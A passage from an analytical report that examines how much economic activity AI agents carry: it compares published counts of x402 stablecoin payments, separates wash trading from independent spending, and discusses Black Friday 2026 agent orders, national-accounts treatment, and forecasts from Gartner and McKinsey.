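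They then used two rules to group wallets that seemed to share an operator. The first links wallets that got their first money from the same source, provided that source funds almost nobody else, so that an exchange's unrelated customers aren't grouped together. The second links batches of addresses with the same rare ending, which people can generate on purpose but are unlikely to get by chance. It takes 112 wallets to account for more than half of the payments, but only three operators once the wallets are grouped.

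### Fictitious, internal and unattributed payments

On an ordinary exchange, investigators look for accounts that trade around the clock, repeat the same amounts and draw on a common source of funds. A legitimate agent may do all three, because it can run at any hour, pays a fixed price per query and is topped up by its owner from a company account. Ling and colleagues therefore rely mainly on whether the money reaches anyone outside the group of linked wallets.

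| Tier | Test | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer has no known group | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

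Most of the fictitious payments came from one episode in November 2025, when three wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times and then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

The internal payments are harder to judge. In the largest group, lnpay, a funder put in $10,000 and topped up 337 wallets in identical amounts. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which received $415,765 and sent 98.34% of it back to the funder. This looks like wash trading, but it could also be the bookkeeping of a payment gateway, which is how lnpay describes itself. A gateway could take card payments from real customers and use transfers between its own wallets to record the purchases. Ling and colleagues compare such transfers to entries in Stripe's internal ledger.

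The paper therefore defines this tier without claiming that each group has one owner. But elsewhere it describes 84.98% of the count, the fictitious and internal payments together, as "operators settling among their own addresses". The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that these payments do not represent independent customers, and even that depends on the grouping. If every internal group with only one piece of evidence against it gets the benefit of the doubt, the share falls to 72.38%, still a large majority.

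### How much could be independent spending

Ling and colleagues put independent activity between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious. The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to sellers in the Bazaar, Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. Most of the uncertainty comes from $12.6 million of unattributed payments to recipients outside the catalogue, who could be private suppliers, ordinary people, or associates of the payer whom the grouping missed.

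The true amount could be below the lower figure, because two wallets may be linked even if no link was found. The figure is still the right order of magnitude for traceable sales. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), from a small anonymous site, traced $32,900 to catalogued sellers on Base over 30 days in the autumn. The figure from Ling and colleagues averages about $20,100 per 30 days.

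Neither bound is an estimate of agents' spending. A person or a script can be an independent customer, and both bounds include such customers.

The catalogue makes the market look larger than it is. Its 25,163 listings for Base lead to only 811 receiving addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. The median address among the 624 had received $3.96 in total.

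Ling and colleagues also tried to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven annotators labelled a sample of 500 payers, and models trained on the clear cases flagged 87.82% of all unattributed payers as likely to be manufactured. This result deserves little weight, and Ling and colleagues exclude it from their bounds, because the annotators could judge only by behaviour and honest agents behave much like wash traders.

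The time of day when payers are active is more informative. On a measure of how far activity rises and falls over 24 hours, where 0 means a constant rate, the median among busy payers was 0.08 for fictitious payers, 0.12 for internal ones and 0.79 for payers of catalogued services. The last group, the most likely to be real customers, thus follows a daily pattern something like a person's, which suggests that people initiate many of these purchases even when software completes them.

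### What it costs to produce millions of payments

Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the count of 136.7 million for about $355,583 in network fees. They sampled 39 receipts, found an average fee of roughly a quarter of a cent, and multiplied it by the count. A second estimate, which allows for lower fees in the busiest months, is about $143,000.

The facilitators pay these fees, so a wash trader pays even less. It needs some USDC to send around, but gets most of it back. The lnpay group parted with $6,917 over 31.6 million payments, or about 0.02 cents per payment.

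Coinbase, whose facilitator handled 64% of the payments, began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026. Daily settlements then fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting fall in the period. The fee is a natural explanation, but some large fleets of wallets were winding down at about the same time, and Ling and colleagues do not try to separate the two causes.

November and December 2025 accounted for 78% of the payments in the study, but the number of active payers fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December and 14,581 in January. The growth in payments therefore does not appear to come from an influx of new customers, which would have raised the number of payers.

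### TRM Labs' test for agents

Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 and tried to estimate how much of it agents actually spent. Hodge then excluded wallets that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money, $25.62 million, remained.

Hodge then applies two tests to the payers. A payer passes the permissive test if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in price. To pass the strict test, it must also keep up this pattern for months and either have registered on ERC-8004 or have bought from more than one seller. Agents account for 7.5% of the screened value (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $154,000) under the strict one.

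The test treats varying prices as a sign of an agent, on the assumption that agents explore while scripts keep buying the same thing. Hodge admits that it may miss many agents, since an agent built for a single job may pay one service the same price every time. A simple script can also pass the test, because it will pay varying prices if the seller charges by the size of each answer. Registration on ERC-8004 adds only weak evidence that the payer is an agent, since anyone can register for very little money.

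The two percentages therefore rest on two reasonable guesses about how agents behave, and the true share could be higher or lower than both. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a commercial count from late October 2026, had similar trouble identifying payers and could match only 584 of 39,843 to a named agent.

### Five sets of wallets

An invented week of payments on Base shows how the methods can give different results. In this example, a known facilitator submits every payment, and the data, weather and headphone sellers each have many other customers, whose payments are not in the table.

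| Wallets | Payments | Value | Tier in Ling and colleagues | TRM's screens | TRM's permissive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wallet sends itself $1 over and over | 1,000 | $1,000.00 | Fictitious | Removed | – |
| Three wallets with one funder pay a cent at a time to an address that returns nearly everything to the funder | 3,000 | $30.00 | Internal | Removed | – |
| A person buys headphones | 1 | $60.00 | Unattributed | Kept | Fails, over $1 |
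| A script buys an hourly weather report for a cent | 168 | $1.68 | Unattributed | Kept | Fails, fixed price |
| An agent buys data at various prices | 40 | $2.00 | Unattributed | Kept | Passes |

The raw total is 4,209 payments worth $1,093.68. More than 90% of that value comes from one wallet whose balance never exceeded $1.

Under the rules of Ling and colleagues, independent activity is at most $93.68, including the internal payments because they might have real customers behind them. If the data and weather sellers are in the catalogue and the headphone shop is not, the lower bound is $3.68. This is more than the $2 the agent spent because the script's purchases also count as independent.

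TRM's screens leave $63.68. The permissive test counts $2 of that, or 3.1%, as agent spending, which is exactly what the agent spent. The strict test excludes the agent because it has bought from only one seller for one week, so it counts no agent spending. If every data purchase had cost five cents, the permissive test would have excluded the agent too.

### The $2.6 billion month

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion in August 2026, by far the largest total. The headline is misleading, because Bitquery counted every USDC transfer by signed authorisation on five blockchains, whether or not it was related to x402. According to the article, 88% of the money went to a single contract on the Arbitrum blockchain, from people who were moving their USDC to other blockchains. Without that contract, the total is $317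 million, which still includes deposits at a trading venue and ordinary shop purchases.

Most of the payments were tiny and made on Base and Polygon, and most of those followed two repeating patterns. On Base, one wallet paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days, 13.2 million payments in all. On Polygon, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. Bitquery attributes 83% of all the agent payments it found to these two patterns, which leaves about 2.2 million a month. But it identifies agents mainly by the size of the payment, so those 2.2 million include payments by scripts.

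Bitquery's summary gives a combined total of about $57,000 for agent payments on Base and Polygon. That appears too low, because the one-cent payments on Polygon alone came to $57,115. At about 0.7 cents per payment, the busy wallet on Base would have added roughly the same amount. The corrected total is still a tiny fraction of $2.59 billion.

Few sellers earned much. The median address among the 54,383 that took a payment on Base in August received $2.50. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers took any payment in August, and almost all of those who stopped had made fewer than ten sales. Of the about 1,300 addresses that had made ten or more sales in July, roughly three quarters were still selling a month later. There may therefore be a small core of regular businesses among many abandoned experiments, although a busy address could also belong to a wash trader.

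Bitquery also reports that the largest facilitator on Base spent about a fifth of the value of a typical payment on network costs. The median payment there was 0.6 cents, so the cost was about 0.12 cents, close to the lower of the two estimates from Ling and colleagues. Across all payments on Base, the cost was under 2% of the total value, because a few large transfers make up most of that value.

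### Why the published totals differ

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine, an investment partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, compares three totals for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, a figure from the x402 protocol's own site, x402.org. Data from the analytics company Allium showed about $3 million, and Artemis, another analytics company, counted $1.6 million after filtering out wash trading. Visa later commissioned a count covering a longer period from Artemis. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) and *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) report a count by Chainalysis, which also sells blockchain data. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a single month on Base, and *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* gives a total for agent-payment protocols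 in general.

| Count | Period | Scope | Filter | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402.org, in Levine | 30 days, reported March 2026 | x402 | None | – | $24 million |
| Allium, in Levine | Same 30 days | x402 | None | – | About $3 million |
| Artemis, in Levine | Same 30 days | x402 | Self-payments and circular flows | – | $1.6 million |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | x402, mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | Identified wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
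| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | x402 on Base | None before sorting into tiers | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | x402 on Base | None | 11.6 million | $639,049 |
| *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* | October 2025 to about August 2026 | Agent-payment protocols | None | 215.6 million | $96.2 million |
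| Bitquery | August 2026 | All signed USDC transfers on five blockchains | None | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| Hodge | Since May 2025, published September 2026 | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon | None before the three screens | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | To the end of September 2026 | x402 on Base | None reported | 138.5 million | – |

The $24 million figure from x402.org was probably out of date. Bloomberg's report appeared on 7 March, according to CryptoRank. In June, Particle News' *Coinbase's x402 tops 100 million transactions on Base* reported that the site still showed $24.24 million and 72.41 million transactions for "the most recent 30-day window". Yet Ling and colleagues counted only 25.3 million settlements on Base between January and 23 June. A monthly figure of 72 million fits November 2025, when Base alone had 64.3 million and the three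 wallets were paying themselves.

Artemis's filter accounts for the fall from $3 million to $1.6 million. It flags wallets that trade with themselves or pass the same money around. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* explains that Artemis keeps the detailed rules secret so that projects cannot evade them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the results, which vary widely. The filter flagged an average of 63.94% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, with a one-day high of 90.21%, but 32.9% in the longer count that began in October.

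Visa's $15.0 million is close to the $12.8 million of unattributed payments in Ling and colleagues, but Visa counts five times as many payments. Removing only the fictitious tier from Ling and colleagues' count leaves 107.7 million payments, much nearer to Visa's 109.6 million. Artemis may therefore detect wallets that pay themselves but miss many linked fleets, although the two studies cover different dates and blockchains. Visa's article also gives the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", but its totals give an average of 14 cents. The Defiant's later article, *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, attributes about 90% of the adjusted spending to roughly 4,000 wallets.

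Ling and colleagues and Chainalysis report almost identical counts, but the Chainalysis count ends three months later, at the end of September. Jin and colleagues found another 11.6 million payments on Base in about July, and Bitquery found 9.7 million in August, so Ling and colleagues would have counted more than 150 million by the end of September using their method. Chainalysis probably leaves out some payments that Ling and colleagues include.

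Jin and colleagues found payments on Base worth $639,049. Bitquery found a similar number of payments, but they were worth $35.9 million. The values differ because Jin and colleagues counted only transfers through known x402 facilitators, while Bitquery included shop purchases that averaged about $35 each at the largest payment processor.

The $96.2 million total is harder to explain, because Hodge found only $52.7 million over a longer period. The larger total may cover more protocols, or it may use a looser rule for counting payments on Polygon, where a trading venue also takes deposits by signed authorisation.

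### Whether agents' spending is growing

Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Fortune that growth was likely to be exponential. Grigera Naón reports two signs of this in the company's data. In late 2025, half of wallets took at least 73 days to go from a first deposit to a first payment, but by the third quarter of 2026 the median was only 18 minutes. The share of qualifying wallets that received another deposit within 30 days rose from about 71% to 90%.

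These changes could come from developers who have begun to rely on agents, or from an operator who funds many wallets and starts them all at once. In one group that Ling and colleagues studied, money went from the receiving address back to the funder 16 seconds after the funder had topped up a payer.

The number of buyers is a better guide, although an operator can inflate that too by opening more wallets. Jin and colleagues counted 16,892 buyers in their 30 days, slightly more than the 14,581 that Ling and colleagues found in January and less than a tenth of the October 2025 figure. October is a poor baseline because people were using x402 to buy a new memecoin called PING. The number of buyers on Base has grown only slightly, if at all, since January. Hodge also found no steady growth. The number of likely agents peaked in the middle of 2026 and then fell, and their monthly spending was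 $5,000 to $11,000.

Some customers are real. Levine names companies that sell browser sessions, image generation and web scraping at a cent a query, and a service that finds sales leads for a few pennies per request. Levine bought the data for the article through x402 for $0.47.

### What the publishers sell

Nearly everyone who publishes these figures has a commercial interest in the subject. Coinbase created x402 and runs its largest facilitator. Visa, which makes its money from cards, paid for its study with Artemis and concludes that both cards and stablecoins will be used. TRM Labs sells payment monitoring and ends by calling for more of it, and Bitquery ends its article by inviting readers to use its data service. Levine's firm invests in crypto companies and discloses that some of its information may come from them.

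Some of these interests favour high figures and others favour low ones. Levine's low figure is more credible because it comes from an investor who would gain from a high one, whereas Bitquery and TRM Labs can win attention by debunking the hype. The two university teams have less commercial interest in the result. Ling and colleagues also promise to release their data and code on publication, which would let others test how they grouped wallets, the step on which their result most depends.

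### Spending outside the public record

Even on public blockchains, the counts are incomplete. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports 8 million x402 payments in a single month on a blockchain that none of the main studies covers. Some totals include Solana, but it has no equivalent of the mark that identifies signed transfers on Base, so Ling and colleagues treat their count of 49.5 million Solana settlements as an upper limit and report it separately.

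Agents also make trades that x402 counts do not include. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets connected to registered agents that offer tools to other software, and 445 of them had sent at least one transaction in 2026. About 15% of their 87,359 transactions were trades on decentralised exchanges, which need no x402 payment.

The Machine Payments Protocol leaves a less complete record. Armani (2026) explains in *Dune Digest 051* that its sessions do not need a blockchain transaction for each small payment, so the blockchain eventually shows the total spent but not the number of purchases. Card payments do not appear on the blockchain at all, so Dune's widely available *Agentic Payments* dataset covers only the protocol's on-chain payments.

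Card payments are probably a much larger omission. Visa expects agents that book flights or manage subscriptions for people to keep using cards, but its article gives totals only for x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol, not for agents' card purchases. A small number of card purchases could add up to more than all the payments on the public record. One $600 flight equals about 10,900 x402 payments at the 5.5-cent average that Jin and colleagues found. If agents booked 1,100 such flights in a month, they would spend more than all the x402 buyers on Base did in the month that Jin and colleagues measured.

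Even complete card data would not show who chose each purchase. When an AI assistant books a flight, the data may show that the assistant submitted the payment, but not whether the assistant or the traveller picked the flight.

Spending inside firms is the hardest to see. A company's coding agent may call a paid AI model thousands of times a day, but the company pays once a month, when someone in the accounts department settles the invoice. When a purchasing agent chooses the supplier for a $1 million steel order, the payment is an ordinary bank transfer, and only the firm's own records could show that software made the choice.

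## Estimating the share of the economy that agents carry

Even if researchers could see in every firm's records which orders software had chosen, they would still have to decide what to count. The $1 million steel order counts as $1 million if they measure the money agents direct, but as only $1,000 if they measure the work agents do. Statisticians do not add the order to gross domestic product (GDP), because the price of what the manufacturer makes from the steel already includes the steel's cost.

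A share also needs a suitable total to divide by. The table gives five possible measures with the total that fits each one.

| Measure | What it counts | What to divide it by | What it shows about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments made | Money that agents send | All payments of the same kind | Activity; direction only where the agent chose the purchase |
| Purchases influenced | Sales in which AI gave advice or a link | All sales by the same shops in the same period | Influence over direction, of unknown strength |
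| Tasks done | Work that people hand to AI | All work, weighted by time or pay | Activity; direction of the work where the agent makes real choices |
| Value added | Sales minus bought inputs | GDP | Benefit, through wages and profits |
| Assets under an agent's direction | Property it can use or sell without approval | All assets of the same kind | Direction |

None of these measures title, which property registers and company accounts record.

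### A $10 purchase that moves $19

Suppose someone pays agent A $10 for a short market report. Agent A pays agent B $6 for the analysis, and B pays agent C $3 for the data. A different company runs each agent, and C buys nothing.

| Company that runs | Receives | Pays for inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $10 | $6 | $4 |
| Agent B | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Agent C | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| Total | $19 | $9 | $10 |

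The payments add up to $19, but the value added is $10, the price the user paid. The other $9 cancels out because each payment between the companies is revenue for one and a cost for another.

If C hired a fourth agent for $2, payments would rise to $21 and value added would still be $10. If one company bought all three agents, they could stop paying each other, and payments would fall to $10. The user would get the same report each time. Dividing payments by GDP is therefore a mistake. If every purchase in an economy worked like the original one with three agents, agents' payments would come to 190% of GDP.

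National accounts, the statistics that produce GDP, would record the user's $10 as household consumption and the other $9 as intermediate consumption (inputs that businesses use up). They have no entry for agents, so statisticians would credit the $4, $3 and $3 to the companies that run the agents and divide each amount among wages, taxes and profit. Agents are not paid wages, so the gain from their work goes to their operators as profit, to the operators' staff as pay, or to customers as lower prices. This division of income is the closest that official statistics come to measuring benefit, but it does not separate profit on agents' work from other profit.

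The result also depends on where the companies are and whether the user is a business. If C's company is abroad, its $3 counts toward another country's GDP, leaving $7 at home. If the user is a business, the whole $19 is intermediate consumption, and the report contributes to GDP only through whatever that business sells.

### Why agents' work inside a firm hardly shows

Suppose a research firm sells $1,000 worth of reports and pays an analyst $300 to write them. It then replaces the analyst with an agent that uses $30 worth of a model supplier's services.

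| | With the analyst | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Inputs bought | $0 | $30 |
| Wages | $300 | $0 |
| Profit | $700 | $970 |
| Firm's value added | $1,000 | $970 |
| Model supplier's value added | $0 | $30 |

Total value added is $1,000 in both cases, if the supplier buys no inputs of its own. The agent now does all the writing, but the accounts show only a $30 purchase and $270 more profit. The accounts would look the same if the firm had found a contractor who charged $30.

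When a firm writes software for its own use, the distortion can be larger. Statisticians count this software as investment, but it has no sale price, so they usually value it at its production cost, which is mostly programmers' pay. If an agent uses $500 of model services to write a program that would have cost $20,000 in wages, recorded investment may fall by $19,500 even though the firm has the same program. A price index could correct for this, but only if statisticians knew how far the cost had fallen.

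Some effects, such as a firm's decisions not to hire people, do not appear in its accounts. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring.

GDP also leaves out most of the unpaid work that people do for themselves. The June report of the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, classed about 35% of weekday conversations and just under half of weekend ones as personal (Anthropic, 2026). In a linked survey, 27% of users reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought. If someone used to pay an accountant $200 for a tax return and now prepares it with an AI subscription they already had, they are $200 better off, but measured consumption falls by $200.

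### Tasks that people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index is among the most detailed public records of what people delegate to AI. It counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", and at most asks for corrections afterwards. It counts a conversation as augmented if the user and the model work through the task together. The September 2025 report found automated patterns in 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The March report (Anthropic 2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly in both by February, so the automated share is not rising steadily.

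The 77% is a share of one company's traffic and can't be converted into a share of the economy's work. It leaves out other companies' models and work done without AI, and it counts a two-minute translation as much as a day of programming. It also counts a task as delegated whether or not the model does it well, although Anthropic (2026) began to estimate success rates in its January report.

The degree of automation also doesn't show how much the AI decides. Translating a document is fully automated, but the text largely determines the answer. In the June report, Anthropic therefore rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude had to decide. Calculations and translations scored lowest, and apps, games and presentations scored highest. The amount of user input also varied by product. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app or Cowork,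 Anthropic's agent for office work, but the median session in its coding agent, Claude Code, contained a single human prompt. The 1-to-5 scores come from an AI classifier and describe choices about the work, such as what a post should cover. They don't show whether the agent could also spend the user's money.

A researcher could get closer to economic value by weighting each task by the pay of the people who normally do it. Computing use would be a poor substitute for pay. The June report found that better-paid work generally uses more computing, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as much text as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Weighting by pay, however, values work at the old price. If competition forced the research firm to pass on its whole saving, each report would sell for $270 less, but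 weighting by the analyst's pay would still credit the agent with $300 of work that now costs $30.

Counts of agents or their hours are an even poorer measure of value. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that agents will outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople will say agents have made them more productive. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Agents did not necessarily produce six sevenths of the company's output, because one employee can run several agents at once and some of the agents' work may be of little use.

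Wilmers and colleagues provide evidence on the direction of change at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. People who cannot read all the output must rely on samples, summaries or other software, so they may formally approve work they have not examined. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the agents and has reorganised itself around them.

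### Firms that use AI

Official surveys cover whole economies, but they ask the much simpler question of whether a firm uses AI at all. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The survey also counts older technologies such as speech and image recognition, so a firm that uses software to transcribe its meetings counts the same as one whose agents choose its suppliers.

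The survey's percentage is the share of firms that use AI, not a share of output. AI use is much more common in large firms, so the firms that use it produce more than 20% of output, but AI may do only a tiny part of their work. The survey therefore gives no useful upper or lower limit on the share of output that agents produce.

Surveys of users cover the work itself, but their samples are less representative. More than a third of the 9,700 people in Anthropic's linked survey expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and Anthropic warns that the sample does not represent the general population. The question was also about what AI could do, which may be much more than people let it do.

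### Black Friday 2026

Shopping is the best-documented area, and the sales at the end of November 2026 produced many new figures. These differ enormously because some count sales that AI influenced and others count orders that agents placed. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, separates visits that start with a link from an assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed and paid for.

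Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to US retail sites rose 91% in one year and 1,373% over two, so it grew nearly eightfold in the first year and less than doubled in the second. Visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors and brought in 103% more revenue per visit. At that rate, a shop that got 1% of its visits from AI services would get about 2% of its revenue from them. Adobe gives shares of revenue for paid search (31.5%), affiliates (25.1%) and social media (4.5%), but for AI services it gives only growth rates and comparisons with other visits.

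The higher purchase rate also does not show that assistants cause people to buy, because someone who has already discussed three coffee machines with an assistant is probably closer to a purchase than someone who tapped on an advertisement. In both cases, the person places the order, not the assistant.

The figures for sales influenced by AI are much larger. *Salesforce Data* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that the software company Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion in "AI-driven sales" for Cyber Week. That exceeds the $48.6 billion that Adobe recorded for all US online spending over the five days, so Salesforce must be covering a wider market. *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (Hale, 2026) reports that Salesforce forecast $357 billion in total spending. If the two forecasts cover the same shops and days, AI would have a part in 21% of sales. Salesforce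 sells shopping agents to retailers and presented the forecast as good news for retailers that already have them.

Agents placed far fewer orders. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same period of 2025, so agents' share was about 0.05%, and probably a little lower, since total spending has grown since then. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. The two figures are closer than they look because the second is a share of orders, not spending, and agents place larger orders. On Forter's network, the average order was $218 for agents and $98 for people buying directly. At those sizes, 0.016% of orders would be 0.036% of sales.

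International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts agents' share at less than 1%. That is correct, but the upper limit is 20 times Stripe's figure of 0.05%. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the same limit from Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture Song, a consultancy that advises brands. Oteh added that the share could reach 10% next year, which would require a 200-fold increase from 0.05%.

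Agents' orders did grow about that fast over the past year, but from close to zero. Forter found 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agents' purchases through Stripe reached 115 times their level on 1 September, a rate of more than $1 billion a year. At exactly $1 billion a year, the level on 1 September would have been about $24,000 a day. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a much smaller increase from the e-commerce company Shopify and notes that nobody has put a dollar figure on these sales. The gap between 3.3 and 197 suggests that the companies define agents' sales differently, though their merchants also differ.

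### Meta's Muse and other consumer agents

Much of the increase came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta introduced in September 2026. Forter first detected orders from Muse in the week of 21 September. By the last week of November, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, compared with 19% for xAI's Grok and 18% for ChatGPT. These figures cover only Forter's merchants and do not measure how many people use Muse.

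Muse, Grok and two smaller agents fill in a shop's ordinary web pages, as a person would. Orders placed this way made up 80% of agents' orders in late November, up from 15% in early September. The rest went through checkout protocols such as ACP. A shop can easily count orders that arrive through a protocol, but it may mistake Muse for a human customer. Forter's business is telling agents from human customers, so it can count agents but also has a reason to emphasise them.

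It is too early to know how many people will keep using these agents. FinWave Japan reports that 41% of people who bought through agents on Stripe over the sales weekend were doing so for the first time. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, said that users seemed to be coming back, but also called this "a three-month-old technology". Purchases also change with the season. Travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending in early November, while ordinary retail made up 63% on Black Friday.

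The order counts include purchases that a person chose and an agent only placed, so they measure agents' activity and give at most an upper limit on how many purchases agents directed. They also provide little evidence about who benefits. Landymore reports that Muse is free and that Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes. Meta would therefore gain from each sale, whether or not the user got a good deal.

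### The $15 trillion and the $3 to $5 trillion

Gartner (2025) made the most widely repeated forecast, one of ten predictions it announced at its conference for technology executives. It predicts that by 2028, 90% of purchases between businesses will be "AI agent intermediated", pushing more than $15 trillion of spending through "AI agent exchanges". The announcement does not define either phrase. An agent that collected three quotes for a human buyer could count as an intermediary, so the forecast could come true even if humans still made the purchasing decisions.

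The announcement gives no method, and its two figures are hard to reconcile. If $15 trillion were 90% of all business purchases, the total would be $16.7 trillion, which is less than businesses in the United States alone spend on inputs each year. Perhaps only part of the intermediated buying would go through exchanges, but Gartner does not say how much. Gartner sells research and advice to the executives it urges to prepare, and refers clients to a fuller report.

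Later descriptions have made the number more misleading. GSPANN, a technology vendor, describes the $15 trillion as roughly half of US GDP. But spending between businesses corresponds to the $9 in the market-report example, which national accounts subtract when calculating GDP. The prediction also isn't limited to the United States. It should be compared with all spending between businesses in the countries it covers.

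McKinsey's *The agentic commerce opportunity* (Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel, 2025) estimates that agents could "orchestrate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion in retail revenue worldwide by 2030, including $900 billion to $1 trillion in the United States. The estimate covers only goods sold to consumers, not services or purchases between businesses. It therefore barely overlaps with Gartner's forecast, and neither confirms the other.

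According to a footnote, the figures are early estimates based on US Census data and forecast adoption rates. The result depends mainly on how many people McKinsey expects to use agents, but the footnote does not give those rates or explain how McKinsey got from US data to a worldwide total. Schumacher and colleagues also define shopping through agents broadly. In their illustration of a typical purchase, the agent presents a few options "for review and approval" before it pays. Many of the purchases in the forecast would then be ones a person chose. McKinsey's later paper, *The automation curve in agentic commerce*, repeats the range but describes it as commerce that agents could "mediate".

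McKinsey advises retailers, and it warns them in its paper that those who hesitate risk losing ground. That does not make the forecast wrong, and consumer agents did become popular within a year of its publication. But the observed figure closest in meaning to the forecast is the revenue that AI influences, which may already be large, rather than the 0.05% of Stripe's payments that agents make. Whether the forecast appears to have come true in 2030 could depend on which of the two is counted.

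### Proposed measures

Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, try to measure the change with public data on AI investment, firms' use of AI, industrial robots, data centres' electricity use and projected changes in jobs. They describe these as "measurable preconditions" and acknowledge that none directly measures how much people delegate. Companies invested $252.3 billion in AI in 2024, for example, but that figure measures spending on building AI systems, not what agents went on to buy or produce.

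All of these indicators could rise while people still approved every purchase. For example, data centres would need more electricity if millions of people generated videos for fun. A robot arm that repeats one weld all day is not an agent, as Gondauri and Batiashvili recognise. They argue that the indicators' joint rise justifies a new economic vocabulary, but an ordinary investment boom would also make the indicators rise together. They rightly avoid merging surveys that define AI use differently, and they rightly don't combine the figures into a single index, which would hide the differences between them.

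Their list of missing data is more useful. No worldwide source yet records which tasks firms delegate, how complete the logs of agents' actions are, what model errors cost, or how often people override an agent. The override rate is relevant to whether people direct the agent, but a firm would have to interpret it carefully. If managers reject one order in a hundred, the agent may be very good or the managers may not be checking. A firm could find out which by adding some deliberately bad orders and counting how many the managers catch.

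The online dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* addresses control more directly. It collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and government, out of concern that people could gradually lose their say as AI takes over their roles. This aim suits questions about who directs economic activity, but the dashboard depends on statistics that others publish, and so far nearly all of those measure how much people use AI.

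Statistical agencies plan to make AI more visible in the national accounts. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international manual for compiling GDP, treats AI as a type of software and encourages countries to show investment in it separately. Most countries that adopt the new edition are expected to do so around 2029 or 2030. The new figures should show how much firms spend on AI systems and which industries own them. They won't show what the systems decide, and they will still understate the value of software that agents write in-house, because in-house software is valued at what it cost to produce.

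The value of assets under agents' direction would be the most informative measure of their control, but no established statistic tracks it. Payment data would miss an agent that manages a $10 billion pension fund and makes no trades for a month, even though keeping the same investments is also a decision about the $10 billion. Regulators could ask funds to report how much an agent may trade without a person's approval. They would also need to ask whether the fund's staff could still run the portfolio without the agent.

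## Models of growth when machines produce for machines

Agents' orders made up about 0.05% of Stripe's payments over the Black Friday weekend, too little to show what an economy would be like if software did most of the work. Economists study that case with models that assume machines can do nearly every job, and use them to work out what people would earn and own.

### Wages when computers can do any job

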